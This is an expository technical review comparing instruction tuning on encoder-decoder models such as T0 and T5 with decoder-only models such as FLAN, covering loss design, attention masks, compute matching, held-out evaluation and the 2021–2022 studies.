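# Does instruction tuning that works on small encoder-decoder models carry over to large decoder-only models?

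## The question and the concepts it needs

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting model is called the base model. Instruction tuning then trains the base model on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with its correct answer, so that it can follow instructions for tasks that were not included in the tuning.

Much of the early evidence on instruction tuning came from encoder-decoder models, which have one part for the input and another for the output. These models had at most 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Nearly all large models today are decoder-only, meaning a single part handles both input and output. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) calls this design the de facto standard. Nearly all large diffusion language models, which fill in masked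 text over several passes, are also decoder-only, even though *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that an encoder-decoder was consistently better for diffusion at equal computation. Whether lessons from encoder-decoder models hold for decoder-only ones therefore matters to anyone who tunes a model now.

### Data and loss

The training data start out as ordinary research datasets. One common kind tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. An example from the dataset MNLI pairs the premise "I hate pigeons" with the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity". Someone then writes a template that turns such examples into instructions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson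 and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the instruction-tuned model T0, gives the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The permitted answers are yes, maybe and no, and the correct answer for the pigeon example is "yes".

Each dataset usually gets several templates, so that a model does not tie a task to a single wording. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) used ten for each of 62 datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of the sentiment of one. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) excluded such reversed templates, because a question-answering dataset that asks for questions no longer fits its category.

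Training then raises the probability of the correct answer. Write $s_i$ for the $i$-th instruction with its input, $t_{ij}$ for the $j$-th token of its answer (a token is a word or piece of a word), and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The loss that Iyer and colleagues minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta\left(t_{ij} \mid s_i,\, t_{i,<j}\right)$$

where $t_{i,<j}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $j$-th. The sum runs over answer tokens only. If "yes" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the pigeon example adds about 1.39 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.11. The words of the question add nothing.

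Unlike instruction tuning, pretraining uses text with no part marked as the answer. Single-task fine-tuning, the older practice, does use marked answers, but it trains a separate copy of the model on each dataset. Each copy doesn't need an instruction because its task never changes. Instruction tuning mixes the datasets, so the wording of the prompt has to indicate the task.

Computing the loss only on answer tokens is a contestable convention for decoder-only models. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and answer tokens a weight $\lambda_r$, which makes the usual loss (0, 1). They tuned five decoder-only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights. The usual loss gave the best average score in none of the 15 pairings of model and dataset,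 and the best weights beat it by 6.55 per cent on average. These results somewhat overstate the case against the usual loss, because one setting among 35 would seldom come first even if the weights made no difference, and the best weights were chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure their gains. Nine of the 15 gains were below 5 per cent, but the other six exceeded 10 per cent, which is harder to explain by selection.

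### The same question in two architectures

Both designs are transformers, networks made of stacked layers in which tokens exchange information through attention. In a self-attention layer the new representation of token $i$ is a weighted average of the representations of the sequence, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$. A mask forces some of the weights to zero and so fixes which tokens can influence which. (Real layers transform the $x_j$ before averaging them, which makes no difference to the masks.)

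In an encoder-decoder model, the whole pigeon question goes into the encoder, whose mask is fully open. The tokens "hate" and "animosity" therefore attend to each other in every layer, even though "animosity" comes later. The decoder then generates the answer one token at a time. Each answer token attends to earlier answer tokens and, through extra layers called cross-attention, to the encoder's final output for every token of the question.

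A decoder-only model treats question and answer as one sequence under a causal mask, which sets $w_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j$ is greater than $i$. Here "hate" attends only to itself and the few tokens before it, so its representation is the same whatever hypothesis follows. "Animosity" attends to "hate", so the comparison of the two sentences can begin only at "animosity". The prediction of "yes" draws on the entire question, but the representations of the early tokens contain no information from the later ones. The order of the prompt therefore matters, because an instruction that comes after a long passage cannot affect how the model represents the passage.

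*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes an intermediate design, a single stack with a causal mask over the output but an open mask over the input. The open mask lets input tokens attend to each other in both directions, which is called bidirectional input attention. This changes only the mask and adds no parameters. Such a model is called a prefix language model or a non-causal decoder. Below, "decoder-only" alone means the causal kind.

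| Architecture | An input token attends to | An answer token attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | all input tokens | all input tokens, by cross-attention, and earlier answer tokens |
| Decoder-only | itself and earlier input tokens | all input tokens and earlier answer tokens |
| Decoder-only with bidirectional input attention | all input tokens | all input tokens and earlier answer tokens |

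The answer-only loss is also more natural for an encoder-decoder model than for a decoder-only one. An encoder makes no predictions about the input, so T0, an encoder-decoder model, was never trained to generate its prompts. A decoder-only model makes a prediction at every position, so an answer-only loss has to exclude the predictions inside the prompt. The prompt weight that Chatterjee and colleagues varied therefore has no direct counterpart in an ordinary encoder-decoder model.

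### T5 and three ways to pretrain

Most encoder-decoder models in this literature descend from T5, the "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer" developed by Raffel and colleagues at Google. T5 treats every task as producing output text from input text, so translation, summarisation and classification share one model design and one loss. For an inference question, for example, it outputs the word "entailment". Its prompts used short labels rather than instructions (an MNLI example began with "mnli"), and Raffel and colleagues usually fine-tuned on one task or benchmark at a time. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters.

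T5 learned from raw text by span corruption, which deletes about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text and replaces each missing stretch with a numbered blank. The T5 paper uses the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The encoder might receive "Thank you (blank 1) me to your party (blank 2) week", and the decoder has to produce "(blank 1) for inviting (blank 2) last".

Prefix language modelling splits the sentence into an input, "Thank you for inviting", and a target, "me to your party last week", and computes the loss only on the target. Causal language modelling, the standard objective for decoder-only models, trains the model without splitting the sentence. The model predicts "you" from "Thank", then "for" from "Thank you", and so on to the end.

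These objectives extract very different amounts of training signal from the same text. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), the first controlled comparison of architectures for instruction tuning, used sequences of 626 tokens. Causal language modelling computes a loss on all of them, prefix language modelling on half on average, and span corruption on about 114, or 18 per cent.

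Span corruption trains the base model to fill gaps, but not to continue a prompt in ordinary prose. Sanh and colleagues therefore started from a version of T5 that other researchers had trained on another 100 billion tokens of standard language modelling, to bring it closer to the format of a prompt and its answer.

### Equal size or equal cost

To say that one architecture beats another, a study has to make the two comparable. It can give both models the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation, but an encoder-decoder model and a decoder-only model that match on one will differ on the other.

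*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for estimating compute. A transformer with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ operations per token in the forward pass, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training uses about $6N$ per token, because the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters, takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass.

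Now let a task have $s$ input tokens and $t$ output tokens. In a decoder-only model every token goes through all the parameters:

$$C_{\text{dec}} \approx 2N(s+t)$$

In an encoder-decoder model with $N/2$ parameters on each side, input tokens pass through the encoder alone and output tokens through the decoder alone:

$$C_{\text{enc-dec}} \approx 2\cdot\tfrac{N}{2}\,s + 2\cdot\tfrac{N}{2}\,t = N(s+t)$$

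With 10 billion parameters, 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the decoder-only model needs about 10 trillion operations and the encoder-decoder about half as many, 5 trillion. A compute-matched comparison must therefore give the encoder-decoder about twice the parameters. Wang and colleagues accordingly compared an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters to a decoder-only model with 4.8 billion, and Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues compared one with 16.7 billion to one with 8.3 billion.

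The simple rule omits some of the compute. Cross-attention made the encoder-decoder of Wang and colleagues need about 10 per cent more compute than its partner. Attention also takes additional compute that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives this compute, relative to $2N$, as the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). For a width of 4,096 and a context of 1,024 tokens, it comes to 2 per cent. At 100,000 tokens it would be twice the compute for the parameters, and the simple rule would be useless. The vocabulary adds another term, which *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes because leaving it out biases estimates for small models. The simple rule is good enough for the early instruction-tuning studies because they cut inputs off at about a thousand tokens.

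The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as in the T5 paper. Raffel and colleagues pretrained several small models by span corruption and fine-tuned them on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. In the table, $P$ is the number of parameters in a 12-layer stack, about 110 million, and $M$ is the amount of computation needed to run one example through the largest model.

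| Model | Parameters | Cost | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 layers | 2P | M | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| Encoder-decoder, 6 + 6 layers | P | M/2 | 80.88 | 68.42 |
| Encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 layers, shared parameters | P | M | 82.81 | 70.73 |
| Decoder-only with bidirectional input attention, 12 layers | P | M | 81.82 | 68.11 |
| Decoder-only, 12 layers | P | M | 74.70 | 55.02 |

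On GLUE, the encoder-decoder beats the single stack with bidirectional input attention by about one and a half points at equal compute, but loses by almost one point at equal parameter count. The standard deviation across repeated baseline runs was about a quarter of a point, so neither gap looks like noise. On SuperGLUE, the two architectures score about the same at equal parameter count.

An encoder-decoder that shares one set of parameters between its two halves matches the single stack on both measures at once, and it still scores higher on both benchmarks. The last row of the table shows a much larger difference. Without bidirectional attention over the input, the single stack loses seven points on GLUE and thirteen on SuperGLUE. These models are tiny and each was fine-tuned for the benchmark in question, so the results don't settle anything about instruction tuning at scale. They do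 suggest that a contrast between "encoder-decoder" and "decoder-only" may be a contrast between attention masks.

Whether to compare models at equal size or equal computation depends on the user's constraints. The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, so someone limited by memory will compare models of equal size, while a company that pays for computation on every query will care more about cost. Models trained with equal computation can also receive different amounts of training signal. Wang and colleagues had every model process the same number of tokens, but the training objectives differed in how many of those tokens counted toward the loss.

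### Levels of "unseen"

Instruction tuning is meant to improve performance on tasks that were not in the tuning data, a phrase with at least three meanings. Iyer and colleagues built one benchmark that covers all of them, with about 2,000 tasks in more than 100 categories.

The easiest test uses new examples of a task the model was trained on. For example, a model trained on MNLI is tested on MNLI pairs that were left out of training. Any supervised learner should manage this, so success is weak evidence that the model can follow instructions.

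A harder test uses a new task from a category the model saw in training. For example, a model trained on MNLI is tested on RTE, another inference dataset with different sentences and perhaps different labels. Much of the model's skill on RTE can come directly from the related training data.

The strict test uses a task category left out of tuning entirely, so a model tested on inference is tuned on no inference datasets. Wei and colleagues adopted this standard. It takes a lot of compute, because each category tested needs its own model, tuned on all the others. Better scores at this level are the clearest evidence of cross-task generalisation, meaning that training on some tasks improves performance on different ones. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) combined the levels in one evaluation, using trained and untrained tasks from the same categories plus one task from a category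 left out entirely.

Iyer and colleagues use "task" to mean a dataset, while Sanh and colleagues use it to mean a whole category, so a "held-out task" is a much stronger test in the second paper. Categories also overlap. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is close to deciding whether one implies the other, and Wei and colleagues dropped paraphrase data whenever they tested inference. T0's training data included paraphrase datasets but not inference datasets, so even two studies that hold out whole categories do not run quite the same test.

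A task category absent from tuning may still have been present in pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to training data for question answering. They searched T5's pretraining text for their test data, but outsiders cannot do this for a model whose pretraining data are secret.

### Tuning gain

The natural measure of what instruction tuning adds is the tuning gain, which is a model's score after tuning minus its base model's score on the same test. This number is easy to misread. Suppose two models take a three-way inference test, where guessing yields 33 per cent. Model A scores 50 per cent before tuning and 62 after, a gain of 12 points. Model B goes from 34 to 60, a gain of 26 points. Tuning appears to have helped B more than twice as much, but B still scores lower than A.

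Suppose B scored 34 before tuning only because span corruption had left it unable to answer questions in the usual form, and a better-suited prompt would have raised that score to 48. B's gain would then be 12 points, the same as A's, even though the tuned model is unchanged. The other 14 of the original 26 points would reflect how poorly the test suited the base model.

In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared both architectures from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. They suspect that their untuned encoder-decoders did poorly without solved examples in the prompt because of the way they were prompted, not because they lacked ability. Wei and colleagues' base model could not handle natural instructions, so they gave it prompts in the style of GPT-3, a large decoder-only model from OpenAI. That is fairer to the base model, but it means the scores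 before and after instruction tuning come from different prompts.

Results also depend on the scoring method. Many studies use rank classification, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes", "maybe" and "no" and takes the highest, so a base model can still score even if it would have generated rambling text. One flaw, which Wei and colleagues note, is that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes and leave little for the exact word on the list.

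Strong base models distort the measure in the opposite direction. A model that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, however good the tuning. Gains on any fixed test will therefore tend to fall as base models improve, so a falling gain does not by itself show that tuning has stopped working and has to be read alongside the final scores.

### Three senses of "carries over"

The claim that instruction tuning carries over from small encoder-decoder models to large decoder-only models can mean three different things, each requiring different evidence.

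"Carry over" may mean only that instruction tuning helps large decoder-only models at all. We can show this without an encoder-decoder model, by tuning a large decoder-only model and finding that it does better than its base model on held-out tasks.

Carrying over may mean that the same recipes work best on both kinds of model. A recipe is a set of choices about how many tasks to include and in what proportions, how many templates to write, whether to put solved examples in the prompts, and which tokens to compute the loss on. To test this, a study has to run competing recipes on both kinds of model and check whether they rank in the same order. Tuning could help both even if the best recipe differed between them, and a team that copied its data mixture from a T5 paper would then get a weaker decoder-only model than it could have.

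"Carry over" may also mean that cross-task generalisation persists as models get larger. Testing this requires models of increasing size, all tuned on the same data and given a strict held-out test. This sense is the hardest to examine in frontier models, the most capable of their time, because their developers seldom disclose size or training data.

A single comparison between two published models can rarely separate these factors. T0 is an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters, first pretrained by span corruption. FLAN, from Wei and colleagues, is a decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained by causal language modelling. Their tuning data, templates and held-out categories also differ, so architecture is only one of half a dozen possible reasons for any difference in their results.

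## 2021: the first two studies disagree about small models

Two teams published the first large tests of instruction tuning within weeks of each other in autumn 2021. Both found that it improved performance on held-out tasks, but they disagreed about how large a model had to be to benefit. Tuning helped an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters and, to some extent, one with 3 billion, but hurt a decoder-only model with 8 billion.

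### A precursor with 140 million parameters

Earlier that year, in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) had tuned a far smaller encoder-decoder model, BART, with 140 million parameters. They built a dataset of 61 tasks, called Natural Instructions, from the guidelines that researchers had given to crowdworkers paid to write and label examples. The tasks include writing a question about a passage and making up a wrong answer to a question.

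"Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions" reports training BART on 49 tasks and testing it on the other 12, all from the same six categories. The scores are in ROUGE-L, which compares the sequence of words in an output with that in a reference answer. BART scored 32 with full instructions, against 13 for a version tuned without instructions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no training on these tasks, scored 24.

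BART's lead over GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times its size, depended on the prompt. When Mishra and colleagues removed the examples of wrong answers from the instructions, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's only to 35. GPT-3 also scored higher, 33 to 17, when they held out all question-writing tasks. Even there, BART scored 17 with instructions and 6 without, which was early evidence that a very small model can use instructions for a new kind of task.

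### T0

Sanh and colleagues worked on a larger scale, starting from a version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 that others had adapted to ordinary text. They asked 36 contributors from 24 institutions for prompts and encouraged them to vary the style. One prompt for a paraphrase dataset, for example, is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions. The training and test data covered 62 datasets in 12 categories. They trained their model, T0, on 39 of these datasets, with about eight prompts for each.

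Sanh and colleagues kept four categories, containing 11 datasets, out of training: natural language inference, sentence completion (choosing the likelier ending of a text), coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or a blank refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word means the same in two sentences). For each dataset, they scored T0 by rank classification on every prompt and reported the median. They didn't use held-out results to select prompts or decide when to stop training.

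T0 beat its base model on all 11 datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of them, with a sixteenth of the parameters. GPT-3's scores came from a single prompt per dataset, probably a well-chosen one. Sanh and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on the inference dataset RTE with ten of their own prompts. One was identical to the published GPT-3 prompt and scored 58.8 per cent. The other nine had a median of 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. T0's median on RTE was 81 per cent.

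The two exceptions were HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and Winogrande, a coreference test. The instructions hurt T0 on HellaSwag, where its score rose from 34 to 58 per cent when Sanh and colleagues removed them and let it continue the text. The same change made little difference on Winogrande. They also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual tests. T0 beat its base model on all of them, though by less than two points on four.

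The smaller T0, with 3 billion parameters and the same training data, matters most for the dispute about size. It scored well above guessing on five of the 11 datasets, including StoryCloze (85 per cent) and COPA (75), which both test sentence completion, and RTE (64). Guessing gives 50 on all three. On the other six datasets, the model was within three points of guessing. Sanh and colleagues concluded that tuning helps at 3 billion parameters, but their full results table has no untuned model of that size. The nearest substitute is the untuned 11-billion-parameter model. The smaller T0 beat it by 7 to 36 points on the same five datasets and was within a point of it on the other six.

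Sanh and colleagues also varied the number of prompts. With one prompt per dataset, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 79 on RTE, against 52 for the base model and 81 for the full T0. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on seven. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as writing a question for a given answer, raised the median on nine. The gains from adding prompts were mostly a few points, so most of the improvement came from training with one prompt per dataset.

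Training on more datasets also helped, but less steadily than the paper's text suggests. Sanh and colleagues write that the medians on five inference datasets rose when they went from 39 training datasets to 49, and again at 55. In their full results, all five are higher at 55 than at 39, but RTE falls from 81 to 65 at 49 datasets before reaching 85 at 55.

### FLAN

Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT, Google's 137-billion-parameter decoder-only model, and called the result FLAN. They used ten templates for each of their 62 datasets and grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. They listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification prompt to fix the flaw they saw in rank classification.

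FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten it also beat GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. These counts use whichever template did best on a small development set, which is a more generous measure than T0's median over all prompts. The next table instead compares FLAN's mean over its templates with T0's medians, in percent correct, on the nine datasets for which both teams report held-out results.

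| Dataset | Guessing | T0's base, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B | FLAN's base, 137B | FLAN, 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 43.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
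| COPA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 68.3 | 67.3 |

The tuned models end up close together on several rows, despite a twelvefold difference in size. The base models don't start close together at all. On COPA both tuned models reach about 91, but the tuning gain is 36 points for T0 and less than one for FLAN. T0's base model was at or near guessing on every row, so it had almost nothing to lose. (CB has only 56 test examples, so one answer moves its score by nearly two points.)

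FLAN improved most on tasks that look least like continuing a text. Its base model scored 42 on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and FLAN scored 77. But FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference datasets. Wei and colleagues point out that these tasks already take the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph, so an instruction is largely redundant.

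Some of the gain came from getting the model to use skills it already had. In French-to-English translation, the base model with no examples scored 7.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With five solved examples it scored 34.7, so it could already translate. FLAN scored 35.5 with no examples.

However, a badly chosen prompt for the base model can't explain the whole gap, because FLAN also did much better when the prompt was optimised separately for each model. Wei and colleagues did this with prompt tuning, which keeps a model fixed and learns a short series of vectors to place before the input. With 32 labelled examples of RTE to learn from, the base model reached 52 per cent and FLAN reached 83 per cent, even though FLAN had trained on no inference data.

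Wei and colleagues varied parts of their training recipe one at a time. They first held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory, without a passage) and increased the number of training clusters from one to seven. The average held-out score rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. In a second experiment, increasing the number of datasets per cluster from one to four added almost 10 per cent. Using ten templates per dataset added almost nothing over using one. The template result conflicts with T0's, although T0's gains from extra prompts were also modest.

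The third ablation removed the instructions from training to test whether exposure to many tasks was enough without them. The scores below are averages over four held-out clusters: inference, reading comprehension, closed-book question answering and translation.

| Prompt during tuning | Prompt at test | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 37.3 |
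| Name of task and dataset | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Name of task and dataset | Name of task and dataset | 47.0 |

The two middle rows make a slightly unfair comparison, because those models first saw instructions at test time. The last row removes that mismatch and is still eight points behind. So at 137 billion parameters, both the instructions and the variety of tasks mattered.

### The size test

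Wei and colleagues next tuned models of five sizes, with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They trained on the same seven clusters, which contain about 40 datasets, and tested on the same three held-out clusters. Tuning substantially improved the held-out scores of the two largest models but lowered those of the three smaller ones.

*Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU* (Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss at about 10 per cent. Scores on tasks in the tuning data rose with model size as expected, so nothing suggests that the training itself failed.

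This is weak evidence for a general rule about size. Wei and colleagues used a single split of clusters into training and test sets, and say that they would ideally have averaged over several. They also tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so tuning could start to help anywhere in that range, even for their own models and data.

The result nevertheless became a well-known example of an emergent ability, one that is absent in small models and present in large ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed instruction following as emerging at 68 billion parameters. They added that T0 had shown the same behaviour in smaller encoder-decoder models, and warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. They ran no new tuning experiment to resolve the conflict.

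### Can forty tasks fill a model?

Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, which would explain why it got worse at new tasks. A large model would also learn from those tasks how to follow instructions in general, and would have enough capacity left to apply that skill to new tasks.

T0 is a good test of this idea because it was trained on a similar number of datasets (39), and its smaller version had less than half the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model that got worse. If only the number of parameters mattered, the small T0 should have declined more. Instead, it improved clearly on five datasets and showed no real loss on the other six, although its base model was so close to guessing that a loss would have been hard to detect. The 11-billion-parameter T0 is stronger evidence because it is only slightly larger than the model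 that got worse, yet it matched or beat the 137-billion-parameter FLAN on RTE, COPA and StoryCloze.

Much smaller models also benefited from training on as many tasks. Albalak and colleagues trained two versions of BART, with 139 and 406 million parameters, on 40 dialogue tasks and tested them on six others. They repeated this with three different splits. The average score rose by 6.5 points for the smaller model and 13.3 for the larger. Adding instructions improved performance by only about 2 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the tasks themselves. This was an easier test than FLAN's because the held-out tasks also concerned dialogue, but the models should not have improved at all if the training tasks had filled their capacity.

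The capacity explanation therefore fails as a claim about parameter counts alone. Decoder-only models might still need more parameters than encoder-decoder models such as BART and T5 to learn the same tasks, but this was already doubtful at the time. Wei and colleagues themselves mention work by Min and colleagues, who had tuned GPT-2 Large, a decoder-only model with 770 million parameters, to learn new tasks from solved examples. Later studies found tuning gains in decoder-only models with about 7 billion parameters, so 8 billion is not a general lower limit.

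Size did matter within the encoder-decoder family. The 11-billion-parameter T0 beat the 3-billion version on 10 of 11 datasets and tied on the other, and the larger BART gained twice as much as the smaller one. Both studies found that tuning helps large models more than small ones, but they disagree about whether it harms the small ones.

### What else differed

The table lists the main differences between the two studies.

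| | T0 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
| Pretraining objective | Span corruption, then a shorter period of prefix language modelling | Causal language modelling |
| Labelled tasks added to pretraining | None | None |
| Prompts | About 8 per dataset, from 36 contributors | 10 per dataset, from the research team |
| Answer scoring | Most probable permitted answer; median over prompts | Permitted answers listed in the prompt; mean over templates |
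| Prompts given to the base model | The same as T0's | GPT-3's |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Tokens in one tuning run | About 25 billion | About 0.25 billion |

Prior multitask training is the easiest explanation to rule out, because neither T0's base model nor FLAN's had any. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) built T0's base model for *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, starting from a later version of T5 that was pretrained without labelled data. The original T5 mixed labelled tasks into its pretraining, which would have given T0 a head start.

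Sanh and colleagues suggested that their more varied prompts might explain the disagreement. Their own ablation is evidence against the number of prompts being the reason, because a single prompt per dataset still produced a gain of 27 points on RTE. The style of the prompts could still matter, since the prompts in that ablation came from the same varied collection.

They also suggested that T0 benefited from combining an encoder-decoder with span corruption, which they considered a far more effective way to pretrain. However, when Lester and colleagues applied prompt tuning to T5 models of five sizes that had been trained only with span corruption, just two of the five worked well. On many tasks the middle sizes copied parts of the input or produced nothing, and scored zero. Training the models on language modelling for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original training, largely fixed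 the problem. Unlike prompt tuning, full instruction tuning changes the model's parameters, so it might have fixed the problem as well. Still, if span corruption helped T0, it may have done so only in combination with the later training on language modelling.

The base models had also received different amounts of pretraining. Wei, Tay and colleagues put the training compute of FLAN's 8-billion model at $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations and that of an 11-billion T5 at $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, nearly five times as much. The 3-billion T5 is a closer match. At about $3N$ operations per token, half the decoder-only rate, one trillion tokens, the length of T5's pretraining, come to

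$$3 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 9 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. At roughly equal compute, then, the encoder-decoder gained on some held-out tasks while the decoder-only model lost ground on average. That makes compute an unlikely explanation for the whole disagreement.

T0 was tuned far more heavily than FLAN. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters, was 33 times as high. Wei and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or 246 million tokens. Sanh and colleagues processed 250 billion tokens across all their runs, and one T0 run took a tenth of the total time, which implies about 25 billion. The small FLAN models might have had enough training to disrupt their existing abilities but too little to learn to follow instructions. This is speculation, because neither team varied the learning rate or the length of tuning, but it fits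 the results at least as well as the idea that the models ran out of capacity.

The choice of prompt for the base model could by itself turn a gain into a loss. Sanh and colleagues gave T0's base model the same prompts as T0, and it did little better than guessing. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN's base models GPT-3's prompts, which look like ordinary text to be continued. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model scores 45 per cent with a GPT-3 prompt and 35 with an instruction, and tuning raises its score with the instruction to 42. Tuning would then count as a 7-point gain by Sanh and colleagues' method but a 3-point loss by Wei and colleagues'. Switching prompts might not have helped T5 much, since Lester and colleagues tried GPT-3's prompts on their adapted T5 and got scores far below those of GPT-3 models of similar size. The opposite test, giving FLAN's instructions to the small FLAN base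 models, is missing.

The studies also differed in how close the held-out tasks were to the training data. T0 was trained on CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and tested on COPA and StoryCloze as held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues considered CosmosQA too close to those two and removed it from training whenever they tested commonsense reasoning. The small T0 made its largest gains on COPA and StoryCloze. Neither its gains on RTE and CB nor those of the larger T0 depend on this overlap.

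Each study used one combination of architecture and pretraining objective throughout, so neither can separate the effects of the two. The studies also can't separate these effects from those of the learning rate, the length of tuning, the answer format or the prompts given to the base model. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the results are hard to compare directly, and Sanh and colleagues left the cause to future work. The first experiment to vary architecture and objective independently came in 2022.

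## 2022: scaling rules found on T5 and tried on decoders up to 176 billion parameters

The studies of 2021 each used about 60 datasets. By the end of 2022, researchers were tuning models on more than a thousand tasks, enough to measure how held-out scores depend on the number of tasks, the number of examples per task and model size. The clearest rules came from experiments on T5. Two other projects tuned decoder-only models with up to 176 billion parameters, and their results show how far those rules hold outside the T5 family.

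### Tk-Instruct

*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,616 tasks in 55 languages from 88 contributors. Many tasks come from existing datasets. Others are intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, such as rating the quality of a question, or simple invented tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a written definition and usually a few solved examples. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions.

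The team kept 12 categories out of training, including entailment, coreference, word analogy and keyword tagging. The 12 categories contain 119 English tasks. The team also removed every training task built from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for tuning. Their model, Tk-Instruct, is a T5 tuned on prompts that contain the task definition and two solved examples. The test prompts have the same form, so its scores are few-shot, unlike T0's.

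For classification tasks, T0 and FLAN only had to rank the permitted answers. Tk-Instruct has to write out every answer, and the score is ROUGE-L. This metric finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the output and in the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, the output $m$ and the reference $n$, the usual version of the score is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

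If the reference is "detailed observation of stars" and the output is "observation of the stars", they share the words "observation of stars" in the same order, so $F = 6/8$, or 75 on a scale of 100. If the reference is the single word "yes", the output "yes" scores 100 and "the answer is yes" scores 40. A base model that gives the correct answer within a lot of extra text therefore loses most of its points.

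ROUGE-L also rewards copying in some tasks, such as grammar correction, where a model that returns the sentence unchanged gets a high score. To check the metric, Wang, Mishra and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare outputs with reference answers on 60 of the test tasks. Across the models they compared, human ratings correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998. The crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference in 77 per cent of cases. Because the check covered so few models, it supports rankings where scores are far apart but is little help in judging differences of a point or two.

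| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | none | 28.5 |
| T5 with added language modelling, untuned | 11B | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11B | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175B | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11B | 62.0 |
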